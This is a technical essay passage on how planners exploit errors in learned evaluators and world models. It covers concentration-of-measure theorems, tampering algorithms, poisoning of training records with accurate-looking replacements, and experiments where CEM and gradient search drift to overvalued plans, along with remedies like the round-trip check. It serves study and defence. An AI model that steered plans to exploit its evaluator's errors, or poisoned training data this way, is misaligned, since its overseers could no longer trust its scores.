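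Concentration of measure holds in every such space. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) used this to show that if a classifier errs with non-negligible probability, almost every sequence of *n* steps can be turned into one it gets wrong by changing at most roughly √*n* steps. They add that the error can be any undesired event. For a planner, we can define it as overvaluing a plan, so only errors in the dangerous direction count, unlike in the sphere theorem.

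The evaluator affects the result only through the probability of that set, ε, which is the base rate of overvaluation.

### Why overvalued plans are close

Suppose the five commands are equally likely and the evaluator overvalues exactly those 200-command plans that have 27 or fewer waits. About 1% of random plans are overvalued. The average plan has 40 waits, so changing 13 of them to other commands makes a typical plan overvalued. About 99% of plans have 54 waits or fewer, so 27 changes are enough for nearly all of them. The distances are small because the number of waits is rarely far from its average. Its standard deviation in a plan of *n* commands is 0.4√*n*, so it only doubles when the plan is four times as long.

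The general proof allows any set of overvalued plans and replaces the number of waits with the distance to that set. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that changes by at most 1 when one step changes. If the steps are independent, such a quantity falls *t* or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2*t*²/*n*). The same bound holds for the probability that it is *t* or more above its average.

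Let *D* be the number of commands that differ between a random plan and the nearest overvalued one, and let *a* be the average of *D*. Changing one command in the random plan changes *D* by at most 1, so the inequality applies.

1. *D* is zero exactly when the plan is itself overvalued, which has probability ε. A value of zero is *a* below the average, so ε ≤ exp(−2*a*²/*n*). Solving for *a* gives *a* ≤ √(*n* · ln(1/ε)/2).
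2. The probability that *D* exceeds its average by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*t*²/*n*).
3. For any *b* above the bound in step 1, the share of plans within *b* changes of an overvalued plan is therefore at least

1 − exp(−2(*b* − √(*n* · ln(1/ε)/2))²/*n*).

Mahloujifar and colleagues use the argument in step 1 to bound the average distance. For the share of plans, they quote an inequality by Talagrand, which gives the bound 1 − exp(−*b*²/*n*)/ε. This bound gives the same distances when the share left out equals the base rate, as in the first column of numbers below.

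| Steps in the plan | Changes that cover 99% of plans, if ε is 1% | The same, if ε is one in a million | Average difference between two random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 19 | 16 |
| 200 | 43 | 59 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 131 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 303 | 415 | 8,000 |

The last column again assumes five equally likely commands. The guarantee is nearly trivial for 20-step plans, because about a fifth of all plans are within 14 changes of any given plan. It is strong for 10,000-step plans, where 303 changes alter only 3% of the steps.

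The base rate matters much less than the length of the plan. Making overvalued plans 10,000 times rarer raises the number of changes by just over a third, because that number depends on ε through the square root of a logarithm. In the example with the waits, the true distance also grows as √*n*, so the rate does not come from a loose proof. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) describes the rate as optimal.

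### How finely the plan is described

The same delivery could be described as a list of 20 streets, 200 commands or 10,000 motor pulses. According to the table, an attacker can reach an error by changing a smaller fraction of the plan when it has more steps, but this holds only if the extra steps are independent. If the robot carries out each command as 50 identical pulses, the 10,000 pulses contain only 200 independent choices. Changing 43 commands means changing 2,150 pulses, so the attacker still has to alter 21% of the plan, and the figure of 303, which assumes 10,000 independent steps, does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits in their experiments by copying pixels, which likewise added dimensions without adding content.

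Only the proposer's separate choices count, and many plans contain few of them. A courier who picks one of two bridges, one of three main roads and one of two side entrances has made three choices, however many turns of the wheel follow.

Hamming distance also gives every change the same weight, although a wrong turn at the first junction matters more than a wait outside the customer's door. Etesami and colleagues allow each position its own weight, provided that the squares of the weights add up to *n*. With 200 commands, no weight can exceed √200, or about 14. The derivation above still holds with weights in place of counts, so for a base rate of 1% the total allowance remains 43. The attacker can therefore change even the command with the largest weight, and no choice of weights restricts the theorem to harmless edits.

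### What a nearby overvalued plan is worth

The theorem assumes that the base rate is above zero, and testing doesn't settle whether it is. If someone checks 10,000 random plans and finds none overvalued, the base rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the rate were one in a million, such a test would very likely find no overvalued plans, yet 99% of 1,000-step plans would be within 131 changes of an overvalued one.

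The theorem's probabilities are those of the proposer's own draws, though, so if the base rate is substantial, a planner can come across an overvalued plan just by sampling. At a base rate of 1%, a planner that draws 100 plans will probably draw an overvalued one without editing any of them. How near an overvalued plan is matters only to a planner that starts from a particular plan and modifies it.

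A planner of that sort would probably start from a sensible plan, such as the bridge route, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem covers all but 1% of the plans that the proposer draws. Random commands almost never deliver a parcel, so the plans that work all fit within the exempt 1%, and they may lie at any distance from the errors. The covered plans are mostly aimless wandering. Changing 96 steps would usually ruin a working 1,000-step plan, but the typical plan in this space already fails to deliver the parcel.

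The overvalued neighbor may also be harmless, like the market route. Since the theorem works for any set, we could apply it instead to exploitable plans, meaning those that outscore the bridge but turn out worse. A sensible evaluator gives very few random command sequences such a high score. If a random sequence of 200 commands has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of being exploitable, the bound rises to 129 changes, not far below the 160 that separate two unrelated plans.

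If the probability ε shrinks exponentially with the number of steps *n*, ln(1/ε) grows in proportion to *n*, and the bound remains a fixed fraction of the plan however long the plan is. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore guarantee a vanishing fraction only when the error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. On-time sequences become rarer at an exponential rate, and so should the sequences that the evaluator believes to be on time, unless the evaluator is very poor. The theorem is therefore much weaker for the overvaluation that would mislead a planner than for overvaluation in general.

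The same argument applies to the plans that are not overvalued, which make up 99% of the total when ε is 1%. For 1,000 steps, at most about two plans in 100 million are more than 96 changes away from such a plan. At least 99.999% of the overvalued plans are therefore within 96 changes of one that is not overvalued. And if 1% of random plans were excellent, 99% of plans would be within 96 changes of an excellent one. The distance argument applies equally to good and bad plans, so if a search drifts towards the bad ones, the cause must be in the scores it follows.

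### The training records as a sequence

Independence is a more natural assumption for the evaluator's training data than for plans, because training examples are independent draws in the standard model of learning. Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply their theorem to the training set, treating each example as one step.

Suppose a deterministic procedure trains the robot's evaluator on 10,000 delivery records, and a fresh set of records has a 1% chance of producing an evaluator that overrates the underpass. Then for at least 99% of possible record sets, an attacker can cause this error by replacing about 303 records. The replacements can all be accurate records of deliveries that might have happened, so checking for false entries would not expose the attack. The chance of the error stays at 1% unless someone deliberately chooses replacements that cause it.

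### Finding the changes

The results above show only that a nearby overvalued plan exists. For independent steps, two papers also show how to find one in a reasonable time. In both, the search must be able to draw samples from the proposer and check whether a given plan is in the target set. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an algorithm that makes about √*n* changes and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The target set's probability must be constant or shrink very slowly as *n* grows.

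Etesami and colleagues removed that restriction. If the target set has probability at least ε, their algorithm moves a random plan into it with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm changes at most a constant times √(*n* · ln(1/(εδ))) steps and runs in time polynomial in *n*/(εδ).

The algorithm goes through the plan from the first command to the last. At each position, it tracks the chance that the finished plan will be in the target set if the proposer draws the remaining commands at random.

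1. If the best possible command here would multiply that chance by at least e^λ, where λ is a small number fixed in advance, use that command.
2. Otherwise, if the plan's own command would divide the chance by at least e^λ, use the best possible command instead.
3. Otherwise, keep the plan's own command.

The number of replacements stays small because the logarithm of the chance can rise only from ln ε to zero, its value when the plan is complete and in the set. Each replacement raises the logarithm by at least λ, while the randomness of the draws lowers it by at most λ²/2 per step on average. If *K* is the average number of replacements, then λ*K* − *n*λ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε), and the best choice of λ gives *K* ≤ √(2*n* · ln(1/ε)).

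For 1,000 steps and a base rate of 1%, the algorithm intervenes when a command would change the chance by about 10%. It makes at most 96 replacements on average, twice the bound of 48 on the average distance to the nearest overvalued plan. These figures assume the algorithm has the exact chances. In practice, it estimates them by sampling many ways of finishing the plan, and it gives up if the chance becomes too small to estimate.

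The earlier algorithm intervened when a command would change the chance by a fixed amount rather than a fixed factor. If the chance starts small, a single unlucky command can reduce it to zero without triggering an intervention.

A planner could not run this search for overvalued plans, because checking whether a plan is overvalued requires its true value, and a planner that knew the true values would not need an evaluator. An attacker or a tester who has a simulator could run it. But a planner can check whether a plan *scores* above some threshold, and the algorithm works just as well for that set. Whether the plan it finds is exploitable depends on which plans score that high. If the bridge route is predicted to take 31 minutes and the only plans predicted to take under 25 go through the locked underpass, any search that finds a plan predicted to take under 25 minutes has found an exploitable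 plan.

The algorithm's running time grows with 1/ε, so it is useless for a target of probability 10⁻⁵⁰, even though the nearby plans exist. For a target of probability 1%, drawing plans at random would soon find a member of the set, but the algorithm finds one close to a plan chosen beforehand.

Changing commands at random would not achieve that. In the example with the waits, redrawing 27 commands at random removes some waits and adds others, so the total typically changes by about three, but a typical plan needs a reduction of 13. Etesami and colleagues prove more generally that, for sequences of fair coin flips, no polynomial-length list of nearby sequences fixed in advance reliably contains a member of every set that holds half of the space. Their proof extends to any search that checks only sequences within the permitted distance, because every check before the first success returns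 "no" and so provides no information to guide the next one. An efficient search therefore has to examine sequences far from the starting point, which the algorithm does whenever it samples a way of finishing the plan.

A planner that randomly changes a few of the couriers' commands may therefore never encounter the errors around their routes, but a planner that uses each candidate's score to choose what to try next doesn't have this protection.

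### Steps that depend on one another

In real plans, each step usually depends on the ones before it, and the theorem can then fail completely. Suppose a proposer flips one coin and writes either 200 lefts or 200 rights, and the evaluator overvalues the plan made of rights. The base rate of overvalued plans is then 50%, but the plan made of lefts is 200 changes away from the overvalued one.

Some kinds of dependence between steps don't prevent concentration. If the robot's plan is the order in which it delivers 200 parcels, the steps are not independent, because it can deliver each parcel only once. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that such orderings still concentrate under Hamming distance when all are equally likely.

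Etesami and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds however the steps depend on each other, but it counts a different kind of change, which they call online tampering. It has the following conditions.

- The proposer writes the plan from first step to last, drawing each step from a distribution that depends on the steps already fixed.
- The tampering algorithm can draw from that distribution after any beginning, and it can check whether a finished plan is in the target set. Without tampering, the plan ends in that set with probability ε.
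- After each draw, the algorithm may override the step, but only with one that the proposer could have drawn at that point.
- The proposer draws all later steps in the light of the override.

With at most a constant times √(*n* · ln(1/(εδ))) overrides, the finished plan is in the target set with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time is again polynomial, in the length of the written plan and 1/(εδ).

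The budget limits the number of overrides, not the distance between two plans. In the coin example, one override at the first step turns 200 lefts into 200 rights. Etesami and colleagues remark that the proposer's original draws follow the same distribution as an untampered plan only when the steps are independent. The number of overrides measures how far the result is from such a plan only in that case.

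This version avoids the objection that dozens of changes would break a plan. If the algorithm overrides the robot's first turn, a competent proposer writes the remaining commands for the district where the robot ends up, so the plan stays coherent. But the new plan may have nothing in common with the bridge route. The theorem about dependent steps is therefore about steering a proposer and doesn't support the claim that every good plan has a bad one nearby.

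Etesami and colleagues apply the result to protocols in which *n* parties each send one message to produce a random bit. An attacker who can replace the messages of slightly more than √*n* parties can raise the probability of an outcome from, say, 1/*n* to almost 1.

An ordinary planner has no such attacker inside it. But it may build its plan one step at a time, sampling several continuations of each possible step and keeping the step whose continuations score best on average. This closely resembles the tampering algorithm, with high scores as the target. If a sizeable fraction of the highest-scoring plans are overvalued, the planner could steer towards them through a series of steps that each look reasonable. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, because the planner chooses steps by a different rule from the algorithm's.

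### Nearby errors that an efficient search cannot find

For some dependent sequences, nearby errors exist but no feasible search finds them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example from digital signatures. A signature is a short string attached to a message. Anyone with the public key can check it, but producing a valid one for a new message requires the private key.

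In the robot example, a dispatcher signs every plan, and the evaluator rejects any plan whose signature does not match. Suppose that changing a few commands in a plan produces one that the evaluator would overvalue if it were correctly signed. The change invalidates the old signature, but a valid signature exists for the altered plan. Because signatures are short, the altered plan with its new signature is still close to the original. An attacker with unlimited time could find the new signature by trying every possible string, but one with realistic computing power could not, unless standard assumptions in cryptography are false.

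The full construction gives each input its own pair of keys and attaches the public key to the input. To stop an attacker from swapping in his own key, Garg and colleagues write the public key in an error-correcting code, which makes any two encoded keys differ in many positions. They also give a version for classifiers that must choose one of two labels and cannot reject an input. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed against this version, while unlimited ones succeed about half the time.

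The tampering theorem does not conflict with this. If the algorithm overrides a command before the dispatcher signs, the plan receives a fresh key and a valid signature. The coded key alone then makes the plan too different from the original to count as a neighbor.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If attackers with limited computing power do worse than unlimited ones on inputs that a computer can sample efficiently, then there must be problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find even in typical cases. The protection in their example comes from deliberately added structure, and they leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification have anything comparable. A plain list of commands has no signature for the evaluator to check.

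## Sampling planners that search a learned world model

Random edits to a plan seldom produce one of the few overvalued plans near it, but a search guided by the model's scores can. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is such a search. It samples action sequences, keeps the ones with the best scores, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats. Tian and colleagues measured how often CEM finds a plan that works and then replaces it with one that fails, by carrying out its current plan in a simulator after every iteration. A planner in real use could not do this.

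### From camera images to a predicted cost

The plan evaluator here is a latent world model. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent state (a list of numbers that summarizes the image), and a predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the actions taken. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used an existing image encoder and trained only the predictor, on recorded trajectories. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller encoder and the predictor together. Its model, LeWM, describes an image with 192 numbers, compared with about 75,000 in DINO-WM.

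The goal is also an image. To score a plan, the planner feeds its actions through the predictor and measures the squared distance between the final predicted state and the latent state of the goal image. This distance is the *predicted cost*, and a lower cost means a better score. The *true cost* is the same distance, but measured from the latent state of the image the plan actually leads to in the simulator. A plan is overvalued if its predicted cost is well below its true cost.

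Tian and colleagues studied three tasks most closely. On Wall, a dot has to pass through the only door between two rooms, and DINO-WM scores the plans. TwoRoom is a similar task, but LeWM scores the plans. On Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target, and LeWM again scores the plans. They used 148 problems on Wall and 200 on each of the other tasks, and every problem had its own start and goal.

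### One iteration of the search

A plan on these tasks has 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the world model predicts one latent state per block. An action on Wall is a two-dimensional displacement, so a plan there is a list of 50 numbers. One iteration of CEM has four steps.

1. Draw 300 plans from a normal distribution. In the first iteration, every number in the plan has mean zero and variance one.
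2. Run each plan through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 30 kept plans.

After 30 iterations CEM has scored 9,000 plans, and it returns the mean of the final distribution.

The proportion of overvalued plans changes as the search runs. Suppose three of the first 300 plans rank among the best 30 only because of errors in the model. They made up 1% of the sample but make up 10% of the plans kept, and CEM draws the next 300 plans from a distribution shifted towards them.

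Tian and colleagues also tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples plans in rounds too. It averages all the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost, instead of keeping only a fixed number of them.

### Longer searches and worse plans

On Wall, the share of CEM's plans that reached the goal peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, but the median true cost rose after iteration 11. Drawing 900 plans per iteration instead of 300 brought no significant improvement.

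The decline was much smaller on the other two tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. Over the whole search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

On 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a plan that had worked with the later plan that failed. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. The failing plans are exploitable, since each scored better than a good plan that the search had already found.

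Model error matters more late in the search because the candidates become more alike. On Wall, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference, but at iteration 20 it was only 44% as large. By then CEM has discarded the obviously bad plans, and much of the remaining difference in predicted cost is model error.

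Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found something similar on two other tasks. In PointMaze a ball has to roll through a maze, and in PushT a disk has to push a T-shaped block into position. They measured how far the best-scored candidate fell short of the actual best one, on a scale from 0 (always the best) to 1 (no better than chance). In a short search, the figure was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the first round of candidates and about 0.6 for the last. After a full search of 30 rounds, the best-scored candidate succeeded about as often as a random member of the last round.

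Yet a larger search improved the plans in their experiments. Going from five rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300 raised the success rate of DINO-WM's single plans on Wall from 16% to 65%. This is compatible with a peak in success, since success also rises at first in Tian and colleagues' experiment, and comparing two budgets cannot reveal a peak between them.

People who work with these planners have known about the problem for some time. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planners that exploit a learned model's inaccuracies. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a planner that follows gradients, predicted error kept falling after real progress had stalled. Tian and colleagues also count how many solved problems a search loses.

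### Counting the problems a search loses

Of the problems that a planner's plan solves at some iteration, the *adversarial rate* is the fraction that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM's plan solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, and its final plan failed 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested. JEPA-WM is a third world model, and Reacher is a task in which a two-joint arm must reach a given pose.

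| Adversarial rate | Task | Planner | World model | Problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 |
| 52% | Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 |
| 47% | Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 |
| 32% | Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 |
| 17% | Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 |
| 16% | Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 |
| 14% | Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 |
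| 8% | PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 |
| 6% | PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 |
| 0% | PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 |
| 0% | PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 |

The rate compares the final plan with the best plan from any iteration, chosen in hindsight. A borderline plan may succeed at iteration 14 and narrowly fail at iteration 30 without any trend in between. This probably accounts for much of the 16% on Cube, where the final plan failed 25 problems that some earlier plan had solved, but the number of problems CEM solved fell by only about nine from its peak. On Wall, the number solved fell from about 83 to 58, which is too large a drop for such fluctuations to explain.

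Even with no losses in 50 solved problems, the true loss rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

All of this comes from a recent preprint on simulated tasks, and no one seems to have repeated its iteration-by-iteration test yet.

### Warning signs that do not work

The planner could reject these plans if it could detect them. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested how well several scores separated later plans that still worked from later plans that had gone wrong. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, so guessing gives 0.5.

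The predicted cost barely separates failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.47 and 0.46. For nearly all the failing plans, that state lies as close to the training data as a real frame does, because CEM has spent 30 iterations pushing it towards an ordinary goal image. The distance therefore can't flag these plans as unfamiliar to the model. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

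The actions themselves are a little more informative on Wall, where some failing plans use larger actions than any in the training data. The share of out-of-range actions had an AUROC of 0.63 there, but only 0.56 on Cube.

One remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range seen in training. On Wall, clipping raised success from 39% to 52% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, success fell from 64% to 61% and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so no limit on single actions can exclude them.

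On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but it also lowered success from 77% to 70%. These figures imply that the search found a solution at some iteration for about 141 problems with clipping, compared with 165 without it. The clipped search lost fewer solutions because it found fewer, so a planner with a low adversarial rate is not necessarily a good one.

### Mislabeled positions on Wall

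DINO-WM's training data for Wall include both images and the dot's recorded position. In the images, the dot moves two units for each unit of action, but its recorded position changes by only one. Zhang and Li independently describe the Wall environment as scaling its actions by two, which matches the images. The model learned both rates and its validation error was normal, so the usual checks didn't reveal a problem.

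As a result, the model predicts that an action moves the recorded position half as far as it does, so CEM finds plans whose actions are too large. The evaluator scores these plans well, but they put the dot in the wrong place.

Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning the model on corrected positions. The adversarial rate of CEM fell from 52% to 5%, and the success rate of its final plans rose from 39% to 82%. When they read the positions off the images instead of taking them from the simulator, the rates were 3% and 85%. Extra training alone doesn't account for the change, since on 50 problems fine-tuning with the original labels gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 84% for corrected labels.

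So most of the failures on Wall came from an error in the training records, much as outdated records make the delivery robot's evaluator overrate the underpass. The causes of the 47% on Reacher and the 16% on Cube are still unknown.

### Good plans that the search never tried

A planner can also fail because its search never generates the right plan, even if the evaluator would have ranked that plan first. To distinguish search failures from scoring failures, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the predicted cost of known solutions in *Search or Scoring?*. They called a failure a search failure if the known solution scored better than every recorded candidate, and a scoring failure if some candidate scored at least as well as the solution.

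With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures on PushT and 19 of 25 on Wall were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures were scoring failures, and the real outcomes of CEM's best-scored plans were worse than predicted by a median factor of 2.3. Jia and colleagues also tested how well the distance to the goal separated good outcomes from bad. The AUROC was 0.94 when they computed the distance on the images the plans really led to and 0.54 when they used the model's predictions, so the fault was in the predictions.

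The Wall result and Tian and colleagues' result can both be true of the same problem, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose an early plan works and has a predicted cost of 0.5, the final plan fails and has a predicted cost of 0.2, and the known solution has a predicted cost of 0.1. Tian and colleagues would call the final plan adversarial, because model error led it to replace a plan that works. Jia and colleagues would call it a search failure, because the search missed a solution with an even lower predicted cost.

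The studies may also have used different trained copies of DINO-WM, since Jia and colleagues took theirs for PushT from a later release. Success rates on Wall vary a good deal between studies. Single CEM plans solved 39 of 64 problems (61%) for Jia and colleagues and 65% for Zhang and Li, while Zhou and colleagues originally reported 74%. Tian and colleagues saw at most 56% at any iteration. The high adversarial rate on Wall may therefore be due more to flaws in one copy of the model than to the task.

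Jia and colleagues then quadrupled the number of samples per iteration. On PushT, where the search was the weak point, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered DINO-WM's predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but its successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

### What is left for dimension to explain

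DINO-WM's adversarial rates with CEM are 52% on Wall, 0% on PointMaze and 0% on PushT. Yet all three tasks have two-dimensional actions, so plans of the same length have the same number of dimensions, and DINO-WM uses the same encoder and size of latent state for each. The amount of training data does not explain the difference between Wall and PointMaze either, since Zhou and colleagues trained on about 2,000 random trajectories for each, although those for PointMaze were twice as long. Correcting the labels on Wall removed nearly all the failures without changing the plan space.

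In another experiment, Jia and colleagues kept the plan space fixed and made the model's predictions worse. They stored DINO-WM's predictor for PushT at lower and lower numerical precision and counted the scoring failures on 32 tasks.

| Precision of the predictor | Share of all tasks that CEM fails by scoring |
|---|---|
| full | 6% |
| 6 bits | 38% |
| 5 bits | 59% |
| 4 bits | 91% |
| 3 bits | 100% |

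JEPA-WM tolerated the loss of precision better, with scoring failures on only 25% of the tasks at 4 bits, but it too reached 100% at 3 bits. The rate of scoring failures ranged from almost zero to 100% depending on the size of the model's errors, even though the number of dimensions stayed the same.

The optimizer's curse does not depend on the number of dimensions either. With 9,000 equally good candidates and independent normal errors, the winner's estimated value exceeds its true value by at most about 4.3 standard deviations on average. The gap could be larger for CEM, because each iteration samples new candidates around the last winners instead of using a fixed set.

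Concentration of measure gives only a weak guarantee for plans of 25 actions. The actions in each plan of CEM's first sample are independent, so the theorem about changing steps applies. If 1% of plans are overvalued, it guarantees that 99% of plans are within 16 changes of an overvalued one. But 16 changes is nearly two thirds of the plan, and CEM can change every action anyway.

Good plans are harder to find when the action space has more dimensions. Maes and colleagues note that CEM becomes increasingly difficult to apply when the action space is large. *IMWM* (2026) describes a test that replaces the learned predictor with the true dynamics. Even with perfect predictions, CEM with its usual budget fails to find actions that reach the goal. Missing the good plans can indirectly help an overvalued one. If the search never proposes the bridge route, the locked underpass has to outscore only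 the mediocre routes.

Longer plans may also be harder to evaluate. Maes and colleagues note that a model that predicts from its own earlier predictions accumulates error over a long plan. When Jia and colleagues put the goal on PushT twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures. This is the best evidence here that the size of the problem matters, but the effect comes from larger prediction errors. None of these studies seems to have varied the number of actions while keeping the errors the same size, which would be a cleaner test.

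### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with the actions that should produce its predicted states, so the two can be compared. Tian and colleagues use this for a repair they call the round-trip check. They train a small network *g* on the recorded data to estimate the actions between two consecutive latent states. During planning, *g* estimates actions from the predicted states, and the planner compares them with the actions in the plan. If the plan calls for a large movement but its predicted states show a small one, something is wrong.

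The network cannot recover every action, because the model predicts only one state per block of five actions. For example, moving right by 1, 2 and 3 units leads to the same place as moving right by 2, 2 and 2. The check therefore compares only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom, *g* accounted for 96% of the variance in these sums, while a network trained to estimate the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

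Write *H* for the number of blocks, *z*ₜ for the predicted state before block *t*, and *s*(*a*ₜ) for the sum of the planned actions in that block. The mismatch of a plan *a* is

*r*(*a*) = (1/*H*) · Σ ‖*g*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *s*(*a*ₜ)‖².

CEM then ranks its candidates by *c*(*a*) + λ*r*(*a*) instead of by the predicted cost *c*(*a*) alone. The weight λ is β · σ(*c*)/σ(*r*), where the two σs are standard deviations across the current candidates and β is a constant that Tian and colleagues choose on separate problems. A good plan now beats a bad one that has a lower predicted cost if

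λ · [*r*(bad) − *r*(good)] > *c*(good) − *c*(bad).

So the check can work without reliably identifying bad plans, as long as their mismatch is larger by enough to cancel the advantage that the model's error gave them.

With the check, CEM's final plans on Wall succeeded 76% of the time instead of 39%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success rose from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. The check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time and does not change the world model.

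Other remedies helped less on Wall. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 56%, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%. ACID, an earlier method that compares single actions instead of sums, gave 64%. Only the models with corrected labels scored higher than the check, and the difference was not significant for the first of them, which scored 82%.

On Reacher, where joint torques do not simply add up over a block, the check raised success only from 37% to 41%. It did not significantly improve any of the six planners with adversarial rates of 8% or less, and most of them did worse with it. DINO-WM fell from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 92% to 88% on PushT, and JEPA-WM fell from 67% to 52% on PushT. The ball in PointMaze has momentum, so the sum of the forces on it may be a poor predictor of where it ends up, and the check may penalize good plans as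 a result.

The network *g* is also a learned function, and CEM now searches against it. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations, even with the check in place, success fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but hardly changed on Cube and TwoRoom.

### Replanning after feedback

In most evaluations of these planners, the agent carries out some or all of a plan, takes a new image and plans again, a procedure called model predictive control. On Wall, the standard protocol also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans start to get worse. In Tian and colleagues' tests under this protocol, the agent solved 54% of the problems after one plan and 88% after two. The round-trip check raised the first figure to 66% but the second only to 89%. On Cube with replanning, CEM solved 70% of the problems without the check and 81% with it.

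Success with replanning can therefore hide how often a single search fails. In Zhang and Li's experiments, replanning after every block of actions raised JEPA-WM's success rate from 77% to 91% on PointMaze and from 74% to 88% on Wall, with the same search budget for each plan. On PushT it made almost no difference (67% and 68%). They also compared a single search on PushT with a replanning agent that split the same total number of samples across smaller searches. The single search solved 70 of 144 problems, and the replanning agent solved 52.

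Feedback corrects the agent's estimate of where it is but doesn't change the model or its errors, so the next search can exploit them again. Feedback helps most when a bad plan can be undone. A dot in the wrong room can go back through the door, and a delivery robot at a locked gate can turn around and lose an hour, but a robot that has driven down a flight of steps may be unable to carry out another plan.

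## Gradient planners and proposers trained on real trajectories

CEM uses the predicted cost only to score sampled plans. But a neural world model is also differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a slight change in each action would affect the predicted cost, and then adjust all the actions at once. Other planners restrict the search to plans that resemble recorded ones. Both kinds of planner can use the same kind of evaluator as CEM, so comparing all three shows how much the results depend on the proposer.

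### Gradient descent on the actions

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner that follows the slope of DINO-WM's predicted cost.

1. Draw a starting plan at random.
2. Run it through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Work backwards through the model's predictions to find the slope of the cost with respect to each action.
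4. Move each action a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and return to step 2.

The planner took 100 such steps per plan, whereas CEM scored 9,000 candidates.

The *model-simulator gap* of a plan is its true cost minus its predicted cost, so a plan with a large gap is overvalued. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap throughout the search on 50 PointMaze problems. Gradient descent lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap grew. CEM's plans had almost no gap with the same kind of model.

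They suggest two reasons. The first is that gradient descent moves away from the recorded trajectories into states where the model predicts poorly, and the errors compound from one prediction to the next. The second is that the predicted cost, as a function of the actions, may have many local minima that don't correspond to good plans. Training the model to predict the next state on recorded data doesn't limit the model's slope, so the slope can be steep in directions in which the data never vary, as Melamed and colleagues showed for a simple classifier.

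CEM is less exposed to such errors, perhaps because its samples rarely fall in a very small region of plan space. Boney and colleagues argued in 2019 that more efficient optimizers are more likely to exploit the model, and that this may explain why planners rarely used gradients.

Gradients do have an advantage when a plan contains many numbers. Agrawal and colleagues also planned human movements from recorded motion data, with 48 numbers per action. Over the longest horizon, gradient descent did better than CEM, even without any change to the model.

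### Two ways of retraining the model

Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, *online world modeling*, the gradient planner makes a plan, a simulator carries it out, and the world model trains on the resulting states. This gives the model data about the plans the planner tends to produce.

*Adversarial world modeling* needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error. It does this much as Goodfellow and colleagues altered their digits, by moving every number up or down according to the sign of the error's slope. The model then learns to predict the original next state from the changed state and action.

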